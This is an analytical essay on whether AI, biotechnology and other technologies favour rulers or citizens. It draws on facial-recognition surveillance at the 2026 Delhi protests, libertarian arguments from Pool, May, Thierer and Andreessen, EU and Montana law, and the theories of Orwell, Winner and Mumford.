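# Technology as a tool of both oppression and freedom: the political dual-use argument applied to AI and biotechnology

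## What it means to say a technology serves both freedom and control

The political dual-use argument is the view that any powerful technology can be used both to dominate people and to free them. Libertarians often use it to argue that governments should leave a new technology alone, while other writers use it to argue for more regulation. People have had this argument about guns, printing presses and the internet, and now have it about artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. The argument includes several different claims, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

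Protests in Delhi in the summer of 2026 illustrate both uses, since protesters and police both had cameras. Students gathered at Jantar Mantar, the city's usual place for demonstrations, after someone leaked the national medical entrance exam. They were led by the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), which began as an online joke after India's chief justice compared jobless young people to cockroaches. Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching*, describe AI-enabled street cameras, drones, a permanent surveillance tower and a police van whose eight cameras matched faces to police databases in real time. According to Roy, in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, the police told India's Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July.

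Other people were pointing cameras at the police. Amnesty International USA's *India* (2026) describes an investigation, based on witness accounts and verified video and photographs, which found that officers had used pellet-firing shotguns, tear gas launchers, batons and electric shock devices against protesters. The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026), a news story about a legal challenge to the surveillance, is illustrated with a frame from a video of the police using their facial recognition equipment.

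### Two senses of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it has little to do with freedom. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821, in force since 9 September 2021, uses it for items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes" (quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*). EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* lists nuclear materials, lasers, avionics, computers and telecommunications equipment among the goods that need a licence. The officials who grant the licences worry mainly about foreign armies and weapons programmes.

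In the political sense, a technology is dual-use if it can increase both rulers' control over people and people's freedom from control, whether or not it has military value. A photocopier is dual-use in this sense because a dissident can use it to copy a banned pamphlet and the secret police can use it to copy their file on the dissident.

The two senses overlap in one part of the European rules. Exporters also need a licence for cyber-surveillance items that buyers are likely to use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Respectus' *EU* gives the legal definition of these items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The likely victims are the buying government's own people. The rule covers only exports, so it does not restrain a European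 police force that buys the same equipment at home.

### Three claims under one slogan

The possibility claim is that any powerful technology can serve either purpose. It is the weakest of the claims and very hard to dispute. Trusilo (2026) applies it to AI in *AI at the nexus of security and freedom*, citing Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state that used AI tools to map water and power systems in the United States. Defenders can use the same tools to spot an intrusion. Facial recognition in the Delhi case is another example, because the same software can match a face to a record in a morgue or at a demonstration. According to the petition that The Pioneer covered, the police had earlier maintained that they would use it only to trace missing persons and identify the dead.

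The parity claim is far stronger than the possibility claim. It says that a technology helps rulers and citizens about equally, and so has no political leaning of its own. People easily confuse the two claims because a list of examples on both sides looks balanced. The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids this mistake in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024). He holds that every technology has both a good and an evil charge, and that one can be stronger than the other. He thinks the good charge is much stronger in digital technologies when people design them properly. Floridi is writing about good and evil, but the same reasoning applies to freedom and control, since a technology can serve both while serving one much more than the other.

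The access claim is the policy conclusion that wide access to a technology protects freedom, because restrictions leave the technology in the state's hands. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) grants that technology's capacity "to either free people or control them often seems balanced", but says that the overall direction favours the individual over the state. It concludes that liberation is more likely if technologies advance with as little regulation and policing as possible. This conclusion rests on technology favouring citizens, not on parity. Someone else could reach the access claim from the opposite premise, that a technology favours the state and citizens therefore need whatever share of it they can get. A good argument against parity is therefore not enough to refute the access claim.

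A made-up case shows how the possibility claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose anyone can download good face-matching software for free. A protester can use it to identify an officer who has covered his badge, and the police can use it to identify the protester, so both uses exist. But the software can only identify people whose photographs are already on file, and the police have a national database while the protesters have a few pictures of officers from social media. If the police can identify 90 of every 100 protesters and the protesters can identify 5 of every 100 officers, parity is false by a wide margin.

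Wider access to the technology does not help the protesters in this case either. An employer with staff photographs can now find out which employees were at the demonstration, and a landlord or a local organiser for the ruling party can run similar searches. The protesters still have no file on the police. They would be better off under an enforced law that barred everyone, including the police, from matching faces at demonstrations. A libertarian could fairly reply that the police would break such a law or exempt themselves from it. That may well be right, but it is a claim about police and legislatures, and the fact that the technology has two uses is not evidence for it.

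Resilience's *Technology that “empowers the individual” can threaten all of us* (2021) describes another danger of wide access. It acknowledges that people can misuse practically any tool, including knives, but argues that the damage a single person can do is growing. If so, the access claim could fail even for a technology that helps rulers and citizens equally, because the access that protects people from the state would also expose them to harm from one another.

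### What would count as evidence

Finding both uses of a technology confirms the possibility claim and nothing more. To test for a political effect, one has to ask whether the technology changes the power of rulers over the ruled, compared with what would have happened without it. As a rough formula:

political effect = rulers' power with the technology − rulers' power without it

"Power" here means what rulers can make people do or stop them from doing, and how much money and effort this takes. A positive net effect on rulers' power means the technology favours rulers, and a negative one means it favours citizens. If the parity claim is right, the net effect should be near zero. A list of uses can show that there are forces in both directions, but not how large they are.

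People in this debate often have different comparisons in mind when they say "without it." For the parity claim, the comparison is between a world with the technology and one where nobody has it. Defenders of the access claim usually compare a world where everyone has the technology with one where only the state does. Both sides can be right. For example, facial recognition might leave citizens worse off than if nobody had invented it, and a police monopoly on it might be worse still.

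The Delhi protests are unusually well documented, but it is still hard to judge how far technology served freedom or control in them. The police say that the database behind the 2,873 matches covers only people accused of serious offences, that 92 of those identified had links to more than ten cases each, and that the system does not build profiles of everyone present. The last claim is about what the police keep. To find a match, face-matching software still has to measure the faces that pass the camera and compare them with its records. Even if the police account is entirely accurate, the number of matches doesn't show how many would-be marchers the police stopped or frightened off.

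The police could also have watched protesters without facial recognition, using officers in the metro stations and hired photographers. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that police were picking students out from footage by their bags or masks, which an officer can do by eye. Tharien said that he "always felt watched" but kept going to the protests, and no count includes people who felt watched and stayed at home.

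It is equally unclear whether the cameras on the protesters' side made a difference. The New Indian Express' *India police used excessive force during protests* (2026) reports that the protests forced the education minister to resign in July, but weeks of street protests by tens of thousands of students may be enough to explain that. Amnesty's investigation, published in late August, noted that no officer in Delhi had been held accountable a month after the worst violence. The police maintain that they used force only after protesters turned violent. By late August, however, the Supreme Court had set up a panel to investigate violence by both sides, and police had opened a case about a protester's pellet injuries after the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi staged a sit-in at a police station. The footage may have helped bring these things about, but nobody has shown that it did.

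Comparing countries is mostly unhelpful for judging a technology's political effects. Youth protests toppled governments in Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka between 2022 and 2025, while protests in India led to one minister losing his job, but India differs from those countries in too many ways for anyone to attribute the difference in outcomes to cameras. Better evidence comes from similar places that got a technology at different times, or from a government that suddenly switched one off.

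### Four features that could tilt the result

Clean comparisons of that kind are rare, so people also reason from a technology's features, such as its fixed cost, the money needed before its first use. High fixed costs favour whoever can raise taxes. Orwell's rule reflects this idea. George Orwell proposed in 1945 that costly, complex weapons favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones give common people a chance. Surveillance towers and fleets of camera vans require a budget, while most protesters already own a phone. The IEET essay's optimism rests largely on fixed costs. It argues that the decisive technologies of the past were too unwieldy for anyone but governments and monopolies to run, but that a synthetic organism, for example, might copy itself, so a single leak could make it available everywhere.

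Apart from the fixed cost of getting started, a technology can have gains from scale, meaning that the thousandth unit adds more than the first. Police can use one face-matching camera to identify who passed one corner, but with a thousand connected cameras they can track where each person went all day. Delhi's police plan a network of facial recognition cameras along with AI-equipped riot vans, according to McConvey (2026), in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*. Additional videos of police violence also help, since several angles on the same blow are harder to deny than one, but that gain probably levels off much sooner.

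A technology also shifts less power if the people it is used on can easily defeat it. A mask helps against a camera that reads faces, though Tharien's account suggests that it helps less when the police are also looking at bags. Officers have countermeasures too, such as covering a badge or confiscating a phone. Critics who doubt that ordinary people can keep up usually cite facial recognition in China.

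The remaining feature is how much the technology leaves rulers dependent on many people's cooperation. Governments have always needed soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse. Facial recognition cameras can replace officers who might refuse to identify a relative in a crowd. *The technology of liberalism* combines this point with the earlier ones, arguing that the lot of the average person has tracked how centralising the technology most essential to national power is and how much mutual dependence it creates. A technology is centralising if it works better or more cheaply for large, well-funded organisations than for individuals and small groups.

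These features can conflict within a single system. A claim about the cost of facial recognition needs to specify which part it covers, because the face-matching software costs almost nothing to copy, while the database and camera network behind it are expensive and get more useful as they grow.

### States and private firms

The word "rulers" leaves open whether companies count, but the Delhi protests give reason to include them. At least one officer there wore Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, a consumer product. A. A. Rahim, a Communist member of India's upper house, brought the petition, and his lawyer told the Supreme Court that private entities host the data taken from protesters, according to The Hitavada's *SC agrees to hear plea against Police's use of 'facial recognition'* (2026). Rahim wants the court to order the police to disclose their arrangements with vendors and private companies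 to delete any biometric data they hold. The law is unsettled, and when the court issued notice on 3 November on a plea against facial surveillance at protest sites, one judge asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place, according to Jain (2026), in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*.

Libertarians generally think the difference between a state and a firm matters most, because a company cannot imprison its customers and they can leave it. Trusilo considers this view of freedom as the absence of coercion too narrow. He points out that nobody forces people to use a dating app or follow an influencer, yet algorithms determine what each person sees and never comes across, and people can lose real alternatives that way without anyone intending it. *I support it only if it's open source* (2025) addresses a different worry about private power. It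 strongly favours technology but takes seriously the fear that "powerful people will use new technologies to perpetuate their economic dominance", and it proposes open source as the condition for support.

Whether a technology counts as a gain for freedom can depend on whether we consider only the power of states or also that of companies. A messaging service that the state cannot censor weakens the state, but may make the company that owns the service much stronger. Someone worried only about states will call that a gain for freedom, while someone worried about both will want to know who owns the company and whether its users could realistically switch to another service.

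### Four positions

Libertarians see state control as the danger, not the tool itself, and most accept the access claim. Writers in the tradition of Orwell and the political theorist Langdon Winner hold that some technologies favour rulers and others favour citizens, whatever their users intend. Others hold that institutions such as laws, courts and elections determine which use prevails, so the same camera network can be tolerable in one country and disastrous in another. Supporters of differential technology development want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and hold that society can choose which come first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates a version called d/acc, which favours defence, decentralisation and democracy.

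## The libertarian case: the danger is control by the state, not the tool

Libertarians differ over many technologies, but the usual argument for leaving a new one alone has four steps:

1. Powerful tools are general-purpose, so any of them can serve good and bad ends.
2. Of everyone who might abuse such a tool, the state has the worst record and the most means.
3. Restrictions bind citizens and exempt the state.
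4. Broad access is therefore safer than restriction.

The argument starts from the possibility claim and ends with the access claim, and it has no need of parity.

The governments of Hitler, Stalin and Mao killed tens of millions of people, and no private group has come close. Critics can answer that dictatorships account for most killing by states, so this history is weak evidence of how a democracy such as Denmark would use face-matching cameras. Libertarians reply that whoever takes power next inherits the cameras and the database.

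The argument also requires that people with wide access to the tool would do one another less harm than a state monopoly would do them, a premise its supporters often leave out. This is plausible for printers and messaging apps, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it would not hold for a technology that made mass destruction easy.

### Pool on law and hardware

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an influential early version of the argument in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983). He expected computer networks to become the printing presses of the next century. In a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013), he wrote that they could be just as free, and that only "political errors" might make them less so.

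Pool's worry came from how American law treated different media. Kirkus Reviews' *Technologies of Freedom* summarises the three models he described. The First Amendment protected print from regulation. Telephone and postal services were common carriers, which had to serve everyone on fair terms. The government regulated broadcasters because officials regarded the airwaves as scarce. Pool feared that as publishing moved from paper to electronic networks, regulators would apply the broadcasting rules to it. Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom Revisited* quotes him calling those rules an "unfree tradition of law".

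US law did treat broadcasters and newspapers differently. In 1969 the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to give airtime to opposing views, and in 1974 it refused to let a state impose a similar duty on newspapers. Robinson (1984), in *Book Review*, sharply criticizes Pool's legal scholarship but agrees with him that scarcity could not justify the difference. Robinson, a law professor and former member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), points out that the FCC's own channel plan of 1952 had severely limited the number of television stations, so regulators had partly created the scarcity they cited.

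But Robinson doubts that the rules for broadcasting were spreading. As electronic media matured over the previous quarter-century, the courts had strengthened the protection of the press. In 1997 the Supreme Court gave speech on the internet the same protection as print. American courts therefore avoided the error that Pool feared, an outcome that fits the policy he wanted but gives little support to his prediction that regulation would gradually spread.

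Pool thought that electronic technology was "conducive to freedom" and that bad law could cancel the advantage, so he did not believe in parity. He defended the access claim with some exceptions, since his guidelines made regulation a last resort but allowed governments to require carriers to connect their networks. An essay from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) cites Pool for only the weaker possibility claim, treating it as an open question whether new technologies will expand or restrict freedom.

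### May and Thierer on permission

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), Timothy May predicted that encryption would let people talk, trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal identity, whether or not governments approved. He expected anonymous networks to change governments' ability to tax and regulate, much as printing had reduced the power of medieval guilds. In 1992 he read the manifesto aloud at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who promoted encryption as a defence against the state.

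May expected the state to object that drug dealers, tax evaders and foreign agents would use the technology, and wrote that many of these concerns "will be valid". He also foresaw markets for assassination. He answered that none of this would stop the technology from spreading. He was claiming that encryption favours individuals over the state, which makes the access claim almost unnecessary, because there is little point in asking permission for something nobody can prevent. Strong encryption is now standard on phones, but governments still collect taxes. If governments can also slow the technology's spread, the concerns May called valid need a better answer than inevitability.

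In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Adam Thierer asks whether inventors must get officials' approval before they release something new. Under the precautionary principle, as he describes it, they must first prove that it will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they may go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and any problems are dealt with afterwards. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that the genetic testing company 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit. Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, makes a similar argument about biotechnology in general.

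Thierer defends the access claim, but he relies less than other libertarians on fear of oppression. His main reasons are that people learn by trial and error, and that caution about imagined disasters means fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. He says his is "not an absolutist position", and he accepts some precaution where a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits supports it.

The political question depends heavily on what counts as harm. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) admits that neither side has a widely shared definition. If losing one's anonymity in public is a serious harm, the case for restricting a cheap app that identifies strangers may already meet Thierer's burden of proof, but it probably doesn't if only injury or fraud counts. His rule also covers only whether an inventor may release a product. Once it is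 released, a police force can buy it like anyone else.

Some critics think the contrast is loaded. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* introduces a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir on how policymakers in the United States and Britain talk about precaution. The lab accuses some of these policymakers of equating precaution with luddism to advance a neoliberal and libertarian agenda. The complaint fits Marc Andreessen better than Thierer.

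### Andreessen and Cowen on decentralisation

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, says that technology "is liberatory", by which he means mainly that material abundance gives people more choice in how to live. He calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and says that a campaign against technology has used names such as "risk management" and "tech ethics". As a venture capitalist, he has money at stake in the outcome.

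Andreessen takes his argument against central control from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about local conditions. No planner can gather it all, but prices let people act on it, because a shortage in one place raises the price everywhere. Andreessen concludes that central planning is bound to fail and that decentralisation benefits everyone.

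Hayek's argument is strong against state planning of the AI industry but much weaker as reassurance about surveillance, because the police can find a dissident without knowing how to run an industry. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, reads Andreessen's manifesto as a creed, noting that "we believe" appears 113 times. That seems right about its form, since Andreessen mostly asserts the link between markets and political freedom.

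Andreessen also disagrees with libertarians who distrust every state. He names statism as an enemy, but he wants America and its allies to be technologically and militarily strong, and thinks that strong liberal democracies protect liberty. Peter Thiel, a technology investor who has called himself a libertarian, does not share Andreessen's confidence that AI is liberating. He thinks that AI lends itself to central control.

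The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more specific argument for optimism in *Maybe AI Isn't as Scary as We Thought*, a column from the period of China's Covid Zero policy. He calls the image generator DALL-E "a tool for boosting individual creativity, not autocracy". His best point is that autocracies could already hire all the writers and editors they needed, so a program that writes or draws adds little to their power, while a person or small business that could never afford a team of illustrators gains a lot. Cowen is right to compare what each group can do with the technology to what it could do before. But he overlooks one benefit to the autocrat, which is that a program on the ministry's own computers, unlike hired writers, won't quit or leak.

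Cowen takes surveillance seriously but doubts that it has helped autocracies much. In his account, China's tracking systems made Covid Zero possible, and the government then kept to the policy at great cost to the economy, so the systems became a liability. This may show that surveillance led China's rulers into a mistake, but not that it made people freer, since those confined to their homes suffered much of the harm. Cowen says that the ultimate political implications of AI are far from clear. He claims that one kind of AI tends to favour individuals, and he doesn't argue for or against restrictions in the column.

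### A close look at the Mises Wire essay

The argument about the state is most explicit in Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, an essay from the Mises Institute, which promotes the free-market Austrian school of economics. The essay begins by criticising AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for warning about "bad actors" without ever including the state, which it says has the worst record of all. It also objects when they say that "we" must manage the risks, quoting the economist Murray Rothbard, who complained in 1974 that this use of "we" disguises the difference between the state and society. On this view, a government differs in kind from a company or a club because it claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

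The essay then proposes asking how far the state controls each new technology and its development. AI does badly on this test because US government agencies funded the early research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. The essay also asks whether the ruling minority or the ruled majority benefits more. It says television arguably strengthened the minority, while social media is now increasing the majority's influence.

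A technology can benefit the ruled even when their rulers control it. The US Defense Department funded the network that grew into the internet, which social media depends on, yet the essay classes social media as a technology that helps the ruled. Government funding of neural networks is therefore weak evidence about whom AI will help.

The television example is also hard to interpret because the effects could come from the technology or from the law. The technology lets a few people address millions who cannot answer back. But the FCC's channel plan kept the number of American stations low, and in many other countries the government ran the only channels. Pool would have blamed the law for much of what the essay attributes to television. The essay has no evidence that could separate the two explanations, and it gives none for its claim about social media.

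According to the essay, AI will benefit both the state and its citizens. Palantir, a data analysis company that Thiel co-founded, supplies US agencies with software that, according to the essay, will increase their power to watch the population. Anthropic has partnered with Palantir and Amazon to offer its models to defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta is also making its models available to the government. Citizens get a research assistant that can summarise a bill in plain language, go through a public budget or check a politician's claim in real time.

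In the essay's examples, what citizens gain is knowledge. Someone who understands the budget can embarrass a minister, but this only matters if a newspaper, a court or an election can hold the minister to account. The agencies don't need such institutions to use what they gain, because they can already make arrests. The essay doesn't compare the two kinds of gain, and it leaves open which side AI will favour. It accepts the possibility claim, rejects parity as a general rule and supports the access claim, warning that the state could block citizens' gains by putting conditions on access to AI. It adds that a lot could depend on whether future AI is mostly open, decentralised and encrypted.

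### Do restrictions really exempt the state?

The premise that restrictions bind citizens and exempt the state is easier to check than most of the argument, because the laws are public. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broad, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government body or a private contractor. The EU's export rules have a similar gap, since they don't cover sales to domestic police.

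The AI Act treats the police differently from the army and the intelligence services. It bars police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser.

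These exceptions are wide enough to worry a libertarian, because a government that wants to watch a demonstration can say that it expects an attack. Still, the rule restricts the state, and it would make it very hard to justify scanning everyone at a protest for any match with a criminal database, as the Delhi police did. Ordinary citizens have no duties under the Act when they use AI for purely personal purposes. Most of the burden falls on companies that develop AI and organisations that use it in their work.

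The premise is therefore right about the military and intelligence agencies, but mostly wrong about the police. Libertarians can fairly say that the exempt bodies are among the most dangerous, and that governments have a lot of control over what counts as national security. They can also say that rules for developers affect citizens indirectly, by determining which products reach them. But the premise describes how legislators often write restrictions, not how they have to write them.

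### The right to compute

Montana has turned the access claim into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 April 2025 according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), treats computing as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. It requires any state or local restriction on lawful private computing that infringes those rights to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply much the same test to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

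If a Montana city banned residents from running an open-weight AI model at home and a resident challenged the ban, the city would have to identify an interest "of the highest order" and show that no milder rule could protect it. Most bans would probably fail. The Act also covers cryptography, which May didn't think needed legal protection, so a state or local ban on encrypted messaging would face the same test.

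The Act lists several interests that can justify restrictions, including fighting fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. This list gives legislators a ready-made defence for restricting the uses that voters are most likely to dislike, which is a weakness because popular uses seldom need a right to protect them. The Act also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though they may do so after deploying the system.

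For anyone worried about domination, a bigger problem is that the Act limits what the government can forbid but not how the government can use computers. It would not stop a Montana police force from buying a van like Delhi's. If a city tried to stop a private company from running the same cameras, the company could cite the Act against the city. The Act also does not change federal law, so it offers no protection from the federal government, which has the most money and the largest intelligence agencies.

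Supporters of these laws argue that people should be able to develop and use AI without what State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* calls a government "permission slip". Thierer makes the same argument. Lee and Castro (2025), in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, attribute such laws to the belief that government overreach threatens consumers more than unregulated technology does. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* calls the movement a "libertarian-oriented backlash" against efforts in both parties to regulate AI.

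By May 2026 legislators had introduced right-to-compute bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, but Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) reports that only Montana had such a law. New Hampshire's House had killed a constitutional amendment in January, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). A separate bill there went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The newer bills appear to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. The preamble to its *Right to Compute Act* closely matches that of Montana's law.

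Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes many state limits on local lawmaking, told Route Fifty that "corporate special interests" were behind the bills. She also rejected the idea of an absolute right to compute, comparing AI rules to indoor smoking bans, which protect other people's health. Some of the advocates' own arguments support her suspicion about business. *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026), testimony from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, cites moratoriums on data centres as an example of the heavy-handed rules the bill would discourage. It also proposes barring towns from approving a data centre and later declaring it a nuisance. A town that does this may be treating an investor badly, but that is different from oppressing its citizens. Libertarians could answer that citizens' AI has to run somewhere,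 but the government's AI does too, often in the same buildings.

### Private power and state contracts

One objection to the libertarian case is that companies can dominate people too. In 1967 the law professor Jerome Barron argued that private mass media endangered free speech in the United States more than the state did (Balkin 2012). Broadband companies have since argued that they can be trusted not to discriminate unreasonably between kinds of internet traffic, because such discrimination would hurt their business.

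Libertarians have several replies. Pool thought that "most monopolies exist by grace of the police and the courts" and would disappear without legal protection. Andreessen goes further and says that markets prevent monopolies. *A Libertarian Vision for Digital Expression* argues that no single service has to host every kind of speech, as long as the internet as a whole gives willing speakers and listeners some way to reach each other. It points to new tools that could make this easier. Other defenders of open technology worry more about companies. The IEET essay predicts that big firms, as well as powerful states, will exaggerate security threats to keep new technologies to themselves.

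Pool's explanation works well for patents and exclusive cable franchises, where the law keeps competitors out. It works less well for a social network, where people stay because their friends are there, not because the law makes them. Pool's guidelines suggest one remedy, a rule requiring networks to connect, which would let people leave without losing their friends. Antitrust law is another possibility. Robinson notes that the Supreme Court had applied it to newspapers, so even the medium Pool treated as the model of freedom was never entirely free of regulation.

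The other objection is that private firms help to build the state's power. Mises Wire raises this objection when it discusses Palantir, Anthropic and Meta, and answers that companies can win favours from a government, but the government clearly "holds the reins". This is partly right, because only the state can imprison people using a database that a company sells. But a company free to develop whatever it likes is also free to sell it to the police, and governments are among the richest customers, so leaving developers alone can strengthen the state that libertarians fear.

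A consistent libertarian could solve this with a law that bars government agencies from buying certain surveillance tools but leaves private use alone. Such a law would fit the premise about the state's record better than a right to compute does. Mises Wire doesn't propose it, and neither Thierer's rule nor Montana's Act includes it. Andreessen would probably oppose it if it covered the armed forces, since he wants the American military to benefit from the country's technology.

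## The case that some technologies favour rulers and others favour citizens

Writers in the tradition of Orwell and Winner hold that some technologies favour rulers and others favour citizens. If they are right, the parity claim is false for those technologies, and a government that leaves them all alone, as libertarians usually want, ends up helping whichever side each one favours.

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

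The best-known version of this view is about weapons. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, Orwell complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly discussed the most urgent question: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that almost anybody would be able to make one once physicists had split the atom. Orwell thought that if they had been right, the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. But President Truman's remarks suggested to him that the bomb was so expensive that only three or four countries could build it.

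From this he drew his rule that an age's dominant weapon favours despotism if it is costly and the common people if it is cheap. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. People could make an eighteenth-century musket almost anywhere, and he thought it had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it, and it was cheap and easy to smuggle. After that, he thought, every military development had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over poor ones.

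Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". When governments acquired tanks, rifles stayed cheap but became much less useful to rebels. The price of defeating a weapon therefore matters as much as the price of the weapon itself. A cheap drone would help rebels a lot less if the army could jam it for even less money.

Orwell expected exceptions to the rule, and some of his own examples fit it only loosely. The Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians used rifles against foreign empires, which shows that cheap weapons can help a weak country against a strong one, but not that they help citizens against their own government. Abyssinia's emperor, whose army defeated the Italians in 1896, was not a democrat, and the victory probably strengthened his position at home.

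### Why equal permission need not mean equal power

The reasoning about cost applies to much more than weapons. Suppose a system for tracking people's movements costs $100 million to build and $1 per member to run, and that whoever builds it splits the bill among its members:

cost per head = building cost ÷ number of members + running cost per member

If a system costs $100 million to build and $1 per person to run, a state with 50 million people pays $3 per person, while a group of 5,000 pays $20,001 per person. Even if the law gives both the same right to build the system, only the state is likely to do so.

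| Who pays | Members | Building cost | Cost per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 50 million | $100 million | $3 |
| Small group | 5,000 | $100 million | $20,001 |
| Small group, after the price falls | 5,000 | $100,000 | $21 |
| 1,000 small groups sharing one system | 5 million | $100 million | $21 |

Free encryption software has no such gap, because a member of the group and a police officer can both download it for nothing. Programmers may have spent years writing it, but each extra copy costs almost nothing. A high fixed cost favours the state when every user has to pay it separately.

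This matters for the access claim because lifting a ban on encryption gives everybody something they can use, while lifting a ban on citywide tracking systems mostly helps organisations that can afford them. Libertarians can answer that small groups are free to pool their money, as the last row of the table shows, and that companies, newspapers and unions exist partly for this purpose. This is a good answer if the groups trust one another and the state lets them cooperate. Otherwise they have to rent the system from a company, which can cut them off.

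Even at equal cost, the two sides may not get equal power, because only the state can arrest the people it identifies.

### Designs that settle a dispute

High fixed costs can also shift power where no government is trying to control anyone. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, revised from a 1980 essay) describes two ways technologies can be political. The design or arrangement of a device can settle a dispute within a community. A technology can also require particular relations of power, or at least be strongly compatible with them. Winner uses "politics" to mean power and authority in any human association, including a farm or a factory.

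His most detailed example of a design with political effects is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the plants and shook the fruit loose in one pass, whereas pickers had gone through the fields three or four times. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and reduced costs by about $5 to $7 a ton. If that saving does not account for the purchase price, a grower had to harvest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons to pay for the machine. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

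Every grower was free to buy a harvester, so this is a case of equal permission with unequal results. Winner doesn't think anyone plotted this outcome, and he cites research that found the inventors weren't trying to help large farms. Lawyers for a group of farm workers sued the university anyway, accusing it of spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this argument would end all research with any practical use. It had a point, since almost every useful machine helps some people more than others, but this doesn't show that the harvester helped large and small growers equally.

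The figures don't isolate the harvester's effect. In 1964 the United States ended a programme that had brought Mexican workers to American farms, and this gave growers a strong reason to mechanise quickly. Some of the upheaval that Winner attributes to the harvester was therefore probably due to this change in the law.

He has better evidence of deliberate design in the case of Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting a union at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. McCormick spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had broken the union. A search for efficiency does not easily explain the purchase.

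Winner's better-known example is weaker. He says that Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks, built low bridges on Long Island to keep buses, and therefore poor and Black passengers, away from a public beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed this, partly because the parkways were closed to commercial traffic anyway.

### Technologies that need obedience

A stronger claim is that some technologies work only if people obey. Mumford (1964), a historian of cities and technology, argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since prehistoric times. In democratic technics, people produce things on a small scale, mainly with human skill and animal power, and the craftsman or farmer stays in charge even when using machines. In authoritarian technics, a central power directs large numbers of people. Mumford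 traced this kind back to the first kings, whose great machines were made of people organised into labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies.

Those human machines had a serious weakness because the people in them could disobey. Mumford thought automation had finally removed this weakness. He called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age".

He also argued that people put up with such a system because it offers everyone food, transport, medical care and entertainment on a scale few people had ever enjoyed, as long as they ask for nothing the system doesn't provide. He called this a "magnificent bribe". The idea fills a gap in Orwell's rule, which explains when people can resist but not why they might not want to.

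Mumford's theory is very hard to test. He believed in 1964 that centralised technology had increasingly cancelled out the rise of political democracy, yet the United States passed the Civil Rights Act that same year. If he could dismiss such gains as part of the bribe, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his theory. He also wrote that the danger did not come from any specific discovery or electronic invention, so citing him as saying that computers favour rulers in every society would be a mistake.

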